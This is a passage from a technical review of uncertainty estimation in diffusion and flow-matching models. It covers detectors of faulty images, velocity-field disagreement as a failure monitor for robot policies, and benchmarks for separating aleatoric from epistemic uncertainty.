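They compared it with two detectors of their own. Local instability regenerates an image from 32 slightly different starting noises and measures how much the results vary. Local dimension estimates the number of independent directions in which an image could change and remain plausible under the model. This method adds a little noise to the finished image and measures the error in the model's prediction of that noise. If the plausible images form a flat surface with k dimensions, the denoiser can remove noise that points off the surface but not noise along it, so the squared error is about k.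 The table gives the AUROC for detecting faulty images.

| Detector | Animal faces | Human faces | Digits | Shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory variance | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Local instability | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Local dimension | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The shapes result is the most surprising, given the detector's success on similar images in 2024. The two tests differ in that Sobieski and colleagues used 250 sampling steps instead of 1,000 and counted misplaced shapes, or more than three shapes, as faults. A detector this sensitive to the set-up must be rechecked on labelled images for every model.

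Local dimension has been more useful for correcting images than for detecting bad ones. Late in generation, the sampler adjusts samples with a high local dimension to reduce it. Two annotators, blinded to the method, found faults in 9.0 per cent of the corrected hands, compared with 29.3 per cent of the originals. The rate fell from 8.2 to 4.2 per cent for human faces and from 6.9 to 5.9 per cent for animal faces, although the change for animal faces is within the uncertainty of the measurement. The correction favours typical images, so it may work partly without identifying the faults.

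It also needs tuning. In a test of 64 images from the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion XL, it lowered the share of faulty hands from 77.1 to 53.1 per cent, but no single setting worked for every image. A patterned background can raise the local dimension as much as an extra finger does.

### Deriving velocity-field disagreement

None of these scores measures whether the output suits the condition. For a robot, a smooth and valid movement towards the wrong object is still a failure. Römer and colleagues' score, velocity-field disagreement (VFD), instead measures how much plausible models differ in the actions they generate for a scene. It is based on the upper bound on mutual information introduced earlier.

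Suppose M plausible models have output distributions p_1 to p_M for one condition, with average p̄. The mutual information between the output and the choice of model is the average of KL(p_i ‖ p̄) over the models. Each of these terms is the mean of log p_i − log p̄ over the outputs of model i. Because the logarithm is concave, log p̄ is at least as large as the average of the log p_j. Putting that average in place of log p̄ can therefore only raise the result:

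I ≤ (1/M²) Σ_i Σ_j KL(p_i ‖ p_j)

VFD averages only over pairs of different models, leaving out pairs of a model with itself, which contribute zero. With two models, this doubles the bound but does not change any ranking.

The formula that gives this divergence in terms of velocities follows from how it changes along the flow. Let p¹ and p² be the distributions of two flow-matching models on the way from noise at t = 0 to data at t = 1. Both start from the same noise, so the divergence begins at zero, and its final value is the total of its changes along the way. A flow moves probability around without creating any, so each density obeys ∂p/∂t = −div(p u), where u is the velocity. Differentiating the divergence, substituting this equation and integrating by parts gives

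d/dt KL(p¹ ‖ p²) = E[(u¹ − u²) · (∇log p¹ − ∇log p²)]

with the average taken over states of the first model. For straight-line paths, the velocity determines the score:

∇log p = (t u − x)/(1 − t)

Subtracting one score from the other cancels x and leaves t/(1 − t) times u¹ − u². The divergence therefore grows at the rate t/(1 − t) · E‖u¹ − u²‖², and integrating this from 0 to 1 gives the formula stated earlier.

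Two Gaussians with variance 1 and means a distance μ apart provide a check. The gap between their ideal velocities is the same at every x:

μ(1 − t)/(t² + (1 − t)²)

Squaring it, multiplying by t/(1 − t) and integrating gives

μ² ∫₀¹ t(1 − t)/(t² + (1 − t)²)² dt = μ²/2

which is the known divergence between these Gaussians. A sum over ten steps, the number the robot policies use, gives 0.498μ². The weight t/(1 − t) has no upper limit near t = 1, but the last step starts at t = 0.9, where the weight is 9.

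### Does disagreement track success?

Römer and colleagues tested VFD on SmolVLA (550 million weights) and two larger policies, X-VLA (900 million) and FastWAM (6 billion). The condition is two camera images, a command and the arm's position, and the output is a short sequence of movements. Most experiments use an ensemble of two. Training large policies from scratch would cost too much, so they fine-tuned one pretrained policy twice on the same data, in a different order each time. Both members may therefore keep the same errors from pretraining.

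The first test used ten long household tasks in the LIBERO simulator. For each task, the researchers compared the average uncertainty in the opening scene with the policy's success rate. The table gives the rank correlation with the sign reversed, so 1 would mean that success always falls as uncertainty rises.

| Score | SmolVLA | X-VLA | FastWAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| VFD | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Generative uncertainty, using the ensemble | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
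| Distance between the members' movements | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.12 |
| Spread of one policy's movements | 0.31 | 0.14 | −0.29 |

Römer and colleagues call this calibration, but it measures ranking over only ten tasks. The weak results in the last two rows make sense because a task with several good solutions produces varied movements even when the policy has learned it well. The distance between members includes that variety because each member starts from its own noise, whereas VFD compares both velocities at the same state.

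Over the first five rounds of training, disagreement between two fine-tuned models also tracked success much more closely than disagreement between samples from a last-layer Laplace approximation. Fitting the Laplace approximation took about five hours per round, while fine-tuning a second SmolVLA took 30 minutes.

### Harmless novelty and real failure

To detect failures during a run, Römer and colleagues computed the score each time the policy generated new movements. They set the threshold using only successful runs, so that about 90 per cent of such runs would stay below it throughout. They tested the method on familiar Push-T scenes, LIBERO scenes with changes such as new lighting or camera positions, and a real robot arm with unfamiliar objects in the background. The arm had to put a bowl on a plate, stack bowls, or put a Lego brick in a drawer and close it.

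Two of the rival detectors detect only unfamiliar observations. One, logpZO, fits a flow model to features of the training observations. The other, RND-OE, trains a network to imitate a fixed random network on those observations and treats a large imitation error as a sign that an observation is unfamiliar. Each cell in the table gives the share of failures caught, followed by the share of successful runs left unflagged.

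| Detector | Push-T, familiar | LIBERO, changed scenes | Real robot, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| VFD | 38%, 89% | 92%, 66% | 60%, 87% |
| logpZO | about 19%, 87% | 99%, 37% | 90%, 49% |
| RND-OE | 15%, 86% | 99%, 35% | 98%, 40% |
| Spread of one policy's movements | 23%, 86% | 75%, 75% | 22%, 85% |

In changed scenes, the two novelty detectors catch nearly every failure, but they also flag most of the successes. Averaged over the three settings, VFD leaves 81 per cent of successful runs unflagged, compared with 58 per cent for logpZO and 54 per cent for RND-OE. VFD's balanced accuracy, the mean of the percentage of failures caught and the percentage of successes left unflagged, averages 72 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for logpZO, the next best method.

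Despite its better averages, VFD misses 62 per cent of failures in the familiar Push-T scenes and 70 per cent in the real drawer task, where logpZO has the higher balanced accuracy. VFD also raises the alarm later. On the real robot, its correct alarms came on average about halfway through the maximum run length, compared with about a seventh of the way through for logpZO. On a measure that gives more credit for early alarms, VFD averages 0.60 and logpZO about 0.59, so VFD loses most of its advantage if the robot has to stop early.

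### Choosing new demonstrations

If VFD measures what a policy has not learned, demonstrations in high-scoring scenes should help more than demonstrations in random ones. Römer and colleagues tested this with a method called SAVE. In each round, SAVE averages the score over each task's opening scenes, then picks tasks at random, favoring the uncertain ones. The randomness prevents one odd task from taking all the demonstrations. An expert demonstrates the most uncertain scene in each chosen task, and both members then train on a mixture of old and new demonstrations.

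In simulation, SAVE's success rate over the last three rounds was 8 to 14 percentage points higher than with random demonstrations, and 2 to 5 points higher than with the best alternative for each policy. On the real robot, with 150 demonstrations, average success was 47 per cent with SAVE and 39 per cent with random choice. Most of the gain came from choosing the right tasks, which added 11.1 points for SmolVLA, while choosing the scene within a task added 3.4.

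This is better evidence of epistemic uncertainty than failure detection is, because the new data reduced the failures. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison that gave more demonstrations to the tasks with the lowest success rates. VFD's lead over other scores also depends on how heavily the method weights uncertain tasks. At one setting, SmolVLA reached 64.0 per cent with generative uncertainty and 59.2 with VFD. VFD's best result, 67.1, came with a heavier weighting, and the main comparison uses each method's best setting. On Push-T, where ten repetitions were practical, VFD beat generative uncertainty in nine.

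### Cost and limits

SmolVLA takes 170 milliseconds to generate a sequence of movements on the real robot. The standard two-member VFD adds 89 milliseconds and has a balanced accuracy of 73 per cent. Using four members raises the accuracy to 78 per cent but adds 251 milliseconds. Comparing the velocities at a single late point on a single path adds only 32 milliseconds and gives 70 per cent. Replacing the second model with a copy of the first, with random noise added to its weights, gives 68 per cent when the amount of noise is suitable, but too much noise reduces accuracy to below 46 per cent.

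Römer and colleagues acknowledge that a task whose opening scene looks simple can still be difficult, for instance when the outcome depends on complicated contact between objects. They also choose demonstrations without accounting for how much training on one task helps with another.

Newer methods are designed to avoid the second model. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) derives a failure signal from the flow itself, without extra evaluations. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026) draws weights from a posterior around one pretrained policy. It warns that a last layer trained to predict velocity may keep only the observation details needed for that prediction. An unfamiliar scene could then go undetected, like the implant in the earlier example that had the features of ordinary bone.

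### Which signal to monitor

Monitoring the condition makes sense when missed failures do much more harm than false alarms. The real-robot test had 85 successful runs and 67 failures. At the average rates in the table, RND-OE would catch about 66 of the failures and raise 51 false alarms, while VFD would catch about 40 and raise 11. A hospital where a radiologist can review each flagged scan might prefer the first result, while a factory that has to stop a production line might prefer the second. A condition monitor can also flag an input before the model generates anything. However, it is nearly useless in familiar scenes, where RND-OE flagged 15 per cent of the failed Push-T runs and 14 per cent of the successful ones.

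Disagreement between models is the better signal for a system that should keep working in new surroundings. It misses errors that the models share, and probably also failures that do not depend on the choice of movement, such as a bowl slipping out of a grasp that both policies would have chosen. VFD gives a score to the condition rather than to each sample, so it cannot identify individual bad samples, which FLARE can do on the grid of clusters.

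Where a domain has clear rules, the best way to detect invalid outputs is to check them directly. A program can count the squares in an image or the bonds on an atom without estimating uncertainty. Where no such rules exist, the results for trajectory variance are a reason to test any score on labelled outputs from the same model before relying on it. An output check will pass a realistic image of the wrong patient's anatomy, and it will miss silent extrapolation, where the outputs look normal.

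Combining monitors involves a trade-off between missing failures and interrupting successful runs. Based on the real-robot rates for VFD and logpZO, stopping when either raises an alarm would catch at least 90 per cent of failures but interrupt at least 51 per cent of successful runs. Stopping only when both raise one would interrupt at most 13 per cent of successful runs but catch only 50 to 60 per cent of failures. Römer and colleagues did not test either combination.

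## How the estimates can be checked

A monitor that catches failures is useful whatever its score measures. It is harder to check whether the score reflects what the model has not learned, because the share of uncertainty due to noise is rarely known for real data. *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) uses five groups of datasets, and the aleatoric uncertainty is known for only two of them, the simulated materials and the face photographs with several labels each.

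### Data with a known answer

With synthetic data, the experimenter writes the rule that generates outputs from conditions, so the true aleatoric variance can be derived from that rule, as in HyperDM's sine-curve test. Checking the epistemic estimate first requires deciding what the correct value is. One candidate is the squared distance between the model's mean and the true mean, but this distance can be small by luck for a condition the model has never seen. Another is the variance across all the functions that still fit the data, but this leaves out any error that the model itself adds.

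Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, combine the two. For squared error, their epistemic uncertainty is

E = V + (m − x̂)²

Here V is the variance of the mean output across the functions that remain plausible, m is the average of that output over the same functions, x̂ is the model's prediction, and E is the expected excess error. If V = 0.04, m = 5 and the model predicts 5.5, then E is 0.29. An ensemble with a disagreement of 0.04 would estimate V exactly but capture only about a seventh of E.

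Wizgall and colleagues made V and m computable by keeping the inputs of 13 real datasets and generating the outputs from known families of random functions with known noise. They ran 17 regression methods, none of them a diffusion model, on the resulting 312 tasks. The rank correlation between estimated and true uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. Every method tracked V better than E, so these estimates tend to miss the error that comes from the model itself.

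They also tested a constraint relevant to last-layer Laplace methods, which makes networks keep different inputs apart in their internal features. It raised the correlation with E by 0.10 to 0.11 for the four methods that estimate epistemic uncertainty from a single network's features, including a Laplace approximation, but made no difference to ensembles or dropout. The constraint targets the problem of a network giving an implant the features of ordinary bone, so it seems worth trying on a denoiser.

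*A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion Posterior Sampling Algorithms* (Zach, Haouchat and Unser, 2025) tests methods that combine an unconditional diffusion model with a known formula for the measurement. The test signals are built from random jumps, which allows a slower classical algorithm to draw samples from the correct distribution for each measurement. The benchmark compares the diffusion samples with the classical ones on tasks such as removing blur and filling in missing values.

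They can also replace the trained denoiser with a nearly exact one, computed by the classical algorithm at every step. Any remaining error must then come from how the method uses the measurement or from the sampler's finite number of steps. The benchmark checks the samples, but the same replacement could also provide a reference value for checking an epistemic estimate. If the sampler noise is held fixed, the difference between the outputs obtained with the two denoisers is the effect of the trained denoiser's errors.

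### Repeating the same condition

Real data can also reveal the true distribution if one condition occurs many times. CIFAR-10H has about 50 human labels for each of 10,000 photographs. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) treat the shares of those labels as the true distribution and compute each model's regret, which is its expected error minus that of the best possible prediction. With only fifty repeats, an estimate of the variance of Gaussian outputs would have a typical error of about 20 per cent. Disagreement between people may also reflect differences between them as much as ambiguity in the picture.

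Repetition suits tasks where someone can produce the output again under the same condition, such as demonstrations from one robot scene or cells under one treatment. It does not suit medical reconstruction, where the aleatoric uncertainty concerns all the chests that could have produced one measurement. Scanning a patient 50 times gives 50 different measurements of one chest. Repetition would instead require many patients with identical scans, who are unlikely to be found.

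### Withholding data and returning it

Even without a known correct value, an experimenter can test an epistemic estimate by changing the training data. The estimate should rise for conditions whose data are removed and fall again when the data are restored. A fixed measure of image clutter would not change.

Pasini, Arlotti and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation methodology for disentangled uncertainty quantification on regression models*, made an early proposal of this kind. They used a synthetic dataset and seven years of weekly demand for industrial gas, in 29 series with low, medium or high variability. They trained a control model on all the data and a degraded model on data with 98 or 100 per cent of one group removed. They then used two statistical tests to check whether the epistemic share of the uncertainty had risen for that group.

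An ensemble and a dropout network passed in almost all configurations. A random forest failed on the highly variable group, and evidential learning, in which one network predicts its own epistemic uncertainty, failed in nearly every configuration. All four methods, none of which was a diffusion model, did poorly when the low-variability group was missing. Removing 98 or 100 per cent made little difference, perhaps because similar data remained in the other groups.

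The epistemic share is risky to test because it also rises when the aleatoric estimate falls. If the epistemic estimate stays at 0.1 while the aleatoric one drops from 0.9 to 0.4, the share doubles. In the experiment that Pasini and colleagues describe in detail, the aleatoric estimate did not change significantly, so this problem did not arise. Reporting both estimates separately would be safer.

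DECU and HyperDM each ran part of this test on diffusion models, DECU with classes that had few examples and HyperDM with training sets of 100 to 800 examples. A full test would have to withhold several different amounts of data, because separately trained diffusion models also agree when they have so little data that they memorise it.

### Changing the noise and the data separately

A score can pass the withholding test and still mix the two kinds of uncertainty. The total uncertainty, for instance, rises when data disappear and also when noise increases. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, call this the total uncertainty trap. They run two experiments on classifiers. In one they train on between 1 and 100 per cent of the data, which should change only the epistemic estimate. In the other they randomise between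 0 and 100 per cent of the labels, which should change only the aleatoric one. They combine the results in an error measure:

UDE = ¼ ( |ρ(u_a, U_a) − 1| + |ρ(u_e, U_e) − 1| + |ρ(u_a, U_e)| + |ρ(u_e, U_a)| )

In this formula, u_a and u_e are the aleatoric and epistemic estimates, and ρ is a correlation. The loss of accuracy in each experiment serves as a proxy for the true uncertainties U_a and U_e. A method that separates the two perfectly scores 0. A method that reports the total uncertainty as both estimates scores 0.5, because the first two terms are 0 and the last two are each 1.

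On four small datasets, the entropy formula averaged between 0.36 and 0.46, depending on how the researchers varied the weights. An ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet scored 0.248, nearly all of it from one term. Its epistemic estimate varied with the amount of data but hardly with label noise (correlation 0.015). Its aleatoric estimate varied with both, and had a correlation of 0.947 with the loss of accuracy caused by missing data.

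Shared pretraining made the score much worse. An ensemble of three networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 from the same weights scored 0.545, slightly worse than reporting the total twice, while an ensemble trained from scratch scored 0.332. These networks are classifiers, but the members of DECU and the pairs of robot policies behind VFD also start from shared weights, so they are obvious candidates for the same test.

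The measure itself is flawed because noise can increase true epistemic uncertainty. The average of n noisy measurements has a variance of σ²/n, where σ² is the noise variance. With 100 measurements, raising σ² from 1 to 4 raises the uncertainty about the true mean from 0.01 to 0.04. A perfect epistemic estimate would therefore rise in proportion to the noise variance, and a perfect method would get a UDE of about 0.25. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, already expected some increase in epistemic uncertainty when they added label noise.

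*Not Just How Much, But Where* uses a ratio with the same weakness. The paper divides the percentage increase in the epistemic estimate by the percentage increase in the aleatoric estimate as label noise grows, and treats any ratio above 0.3 as substantial contamination. A perfect estimate of the variances in the example has a ratio of 1, so it would be classed as substantially contaminated.

Hard cases are often both noisy and poorly learned, so the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties can be strongly correlated. Paplhám and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between them on CIFAR-10H. A low correlation between the estimates therefore does not prove that a method has separated the two well, although *HybridFlow* presents it that way. De Jong and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark that counted correlations of at least 0.88 between the estimates on CIFAR-10 as a failure, but those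 correlations may have been roughly right. For the same reason, the correlations above 0.94 that Guilhoto and colleagues cite are weaker evidence of leakage than they appear.

Wizgall and colleagues handle this better by subtracting the true correlation from the estimated one. In their tasks, the true aleatoric variance and V have an average correlation of 0.42. An ordinary ensemble's estimates have a correlation of 0.36, which is slightly too low, and those of one method based on decision trees have a correlation of 1.00. But the methods with the least excess correlation did not give the most accurate estimates, so this check cannot replace comparing the estimates with the true values.

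### What filtering and failure prediction can show

Much of the evidence for diffusion models comes from filtering. According to Paplhám and colleagues, the best score depends on the aim, and the best one for lowering the average error of the accepted cases is the total, A + E, where A is the aleatoric part and E the epistemic part. Suppose one condition has A = 1.0 and E = 0.04, another has A = 0.1 and E = 0.10, and the user can keep only one. Filtering by a perfect epistemic score keeps the first, with an expected error of 1.04. Filtering by the total keeps the second, with an expected error of 0.20. An accurate epistemic score can therefore perform worse at filtering than the total because it leaves out aleatoric uncertainty.

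If filtering generated images by estimated uncertainty improves their measured quality, the improvement may come from typicality or clutter rather than from epistemic or even total uncertainty. The usual measures reward sets of images that resemble real ones, so filtering by typicality improves the results directly, as the realism score did on ImageNet. Filtering by clutter may also improve them by removing scenes that the model renders badly. A fairer test would compare images with similar clutter and typicality to check whether the epistemic score still separates good images from bad ones.

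Error and failure prediction have the same limit, since a robot can fail because the scene is ambiguous or because a bowl slips. On CIFAR-10H, where regret made up 69 per cent of the typical model's error, filtering and true regret ranked 14 methods almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. On Treeversity#6, another image dataset, training on all the annotators' labels cut regret's share to 23 per cent, and the correlation fell to 0.25. These tests did not include diffusion models.

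Detecting unfamiliar inputs is yet another task. The best possible score is the density of unfamiliar inputs divided by that of familiar ones, and neither density depends on what the model predicts. On CIFAR-10H, the ranking by this task had a correlation of only 0.18 with the ranking by regret when the unfamiliar images were similar to the familiar ones, and 0.04 when they were very different.

Wizgall and colleagues found that how well the ranking of methods by the accuracy of their epistemic estimates matches their ranking by detection of unfamiliar inputs depends on the kind of novelty. They trained on white wines and used red wines as the unfamiliar inputs. Red wines lie far from white ones in the data, and methods with accurate epistemic estimates detected them well. When they compared only red and white wines at equal distances from the training data, the two rankings barely agreed.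 The ensemble then detected red wines best, with an AUROC of 0.67, and the two best methods from the main benchmark performed close to chance.

Another test is to collect data where the score is high and see whether the model improves, but even a good estimator can fail it. Paplhám and colleagues tried this with the true regret, the score a perfect estimator would give. On most of their datasets, choosing labels this way matched random selection or did worse, though it helped on the photographs with age labels. The regret at one input does not measure how much a label there would improve predictions elsewhere. The gains from SAVE are therefore good evidence that VFD helps to choose demonstrations, but weaker evidence that it measures ignorance.

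### Why coverage says nothing about the split

Suppose two methods both predict a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.04. One attributes 1.00 to noise and 0.04 to ignorance, and the other does the reverse. Their 90 per cent intervals are identical, so they have the same coverage on any data. They also get the same CRPS, as well as the same value for any other score computed from the predicted distribution as a whole.

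Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, add that a model of the wrong form can still have correct coverage. Coverage is also difficult to test in diffusion models. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) notes that its version of the coverage test needs the density of the predicted distribution, which models that only produce samples do not readily supply. Checking each pixel separately avoids the need for this density but ignores how the pixels vary together.

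Kneissl and colleagues tested intervals from one version of their diffusion model that were meant to contain 95 per cent of true values. The intervals contained practically all of the true values on two physics equations and 84 per cent on temperature forecasts, so the total uncertainty was too wide for the equations and too narrow for the forecasts. They also plot separate aleatoric and epistemic estimates for one of the equations, which describes a chaotic system, and only the aleatoric estimate grows as the forecast gets longer. That is plausible, but they leave a closer examination of the epistemic estimate, and a test of whether it detects unfamiliar inputs, to future work.

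### Whether the distinction is relative

Some researchers doubt that uncertainty has a single correct split into aleatoric and epistemic parts. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that people use these two terms for too many different quantities. It defines the reducible part as the current uncertainty minus what would remain after unlimited new data. This depends on the learning method and on which data arrive, since a million more scans without implants would teach a model little about implants. It also depends on the decision the estimate is for. Variance is the right measure for a single number scored by squared error, and entropy is the right measure for a whole distribution scored by log-probability. The earlier pair N(0,1) and N(0,4) can therefore have no epistemic variance but positive mutual information without contradiction.

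Whether an error is aleatoric or epistemic also depends on the available inputs. Suppose a robot lifts closed boxes, half of which need a force of 10 newtons and half 20. From the camera image alone, the best prediction is 15, with a variance of 25, and more demonstrations will not reduce that variance. If a scale under the box provides another input, the weight determines the force, so the true aleatoric variance is zero. A model with no training data from the scale still predicts 15 and has an average squared error of 25, but all of that error is now epistemic.

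Haußmann and colleagues give another example, a die roll, which is random only for a model that does not track the die's motion. They say the argument has a limit in quantum physics because, on the standard account, no richer model would predict when an atom decays.

Defenders of the distinction can accept most of this and still use the split to decide what to do next, once someone has stated the inputs, the model and the dataset. In de Jong and colleagues' example, a clearly visible but unfamiliar object needs a person or a better model, while a hidden object needs a new photograph. With the boxes, a high aleatoric estimate is a reason to buy the scale, and a high epistemic estimate afterwards is a reason to record demonstrations with it. *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (2025) applies the idea to collecting several types of data. But if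 the system has to act at once, the source of its uncertainty may not matter, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) concede in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*.

Bickford Smith and colleagues hold a similar view. They find that mutual information can be a very poor estimate of how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove, yet works better than total entropy for choosing new training data. They suggest that it tracks how much the next observation will reveal about the weights, which matters more for that choice than the effect of unlimited data. The objection does rule out reporting an epistemic value without stating the model, inputs and data behind it.

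### A minimum test

No benchmark described here compares the rival epistemic estimates for diffusion models on one conditional task with a known answer. A small one would be enough to distinguish them. Each condition could consist of a position and a colour, and the output could be a single number drawn from a known distribution that the colour never affects. The training data would include many but not all colours. The correct response of an epistemic estimate would then depend on the region of conditions.

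| Region of conditions | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, many examples | near zero | low |
| Two answers, many examples | the known variance | low |
| One answer that changes rapidly, many examples | near zero | high if training stops early, low later |
| One answer, examples withheld | no fixed target | high, then low when the examples return |
| Familiar position, new colour | same as for familiar colours | low |

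All the methods should use the same network and a similar amount of computation, with at least ten repetitions. The experimenter can check the size of the estimates by retraining the model on many fresh datasets and measuring how much its mean output varies. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) proposes a reference of this kind to compare estimates against. The experimenter should also report the squared error of the average output, because the variation between runs does not show errors that every run shares.

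The comparison should include three controls that take little compute: the spread of one model's samples, the distance to the nearest training condition, and the disagreement after adding random noise to the weights. Sample spread should fail on the row with two answers, and distance should fail on the new colour. If a Laplace posterior does no better than random noise when the examples are removed and then restored, its curvature adds nothing. The third row would test whether smoothing by an ensemble of flow models is wrongly measured as ambiguity. Running every test with both DDPM and DDIM would show which estimates depend on the sampler.
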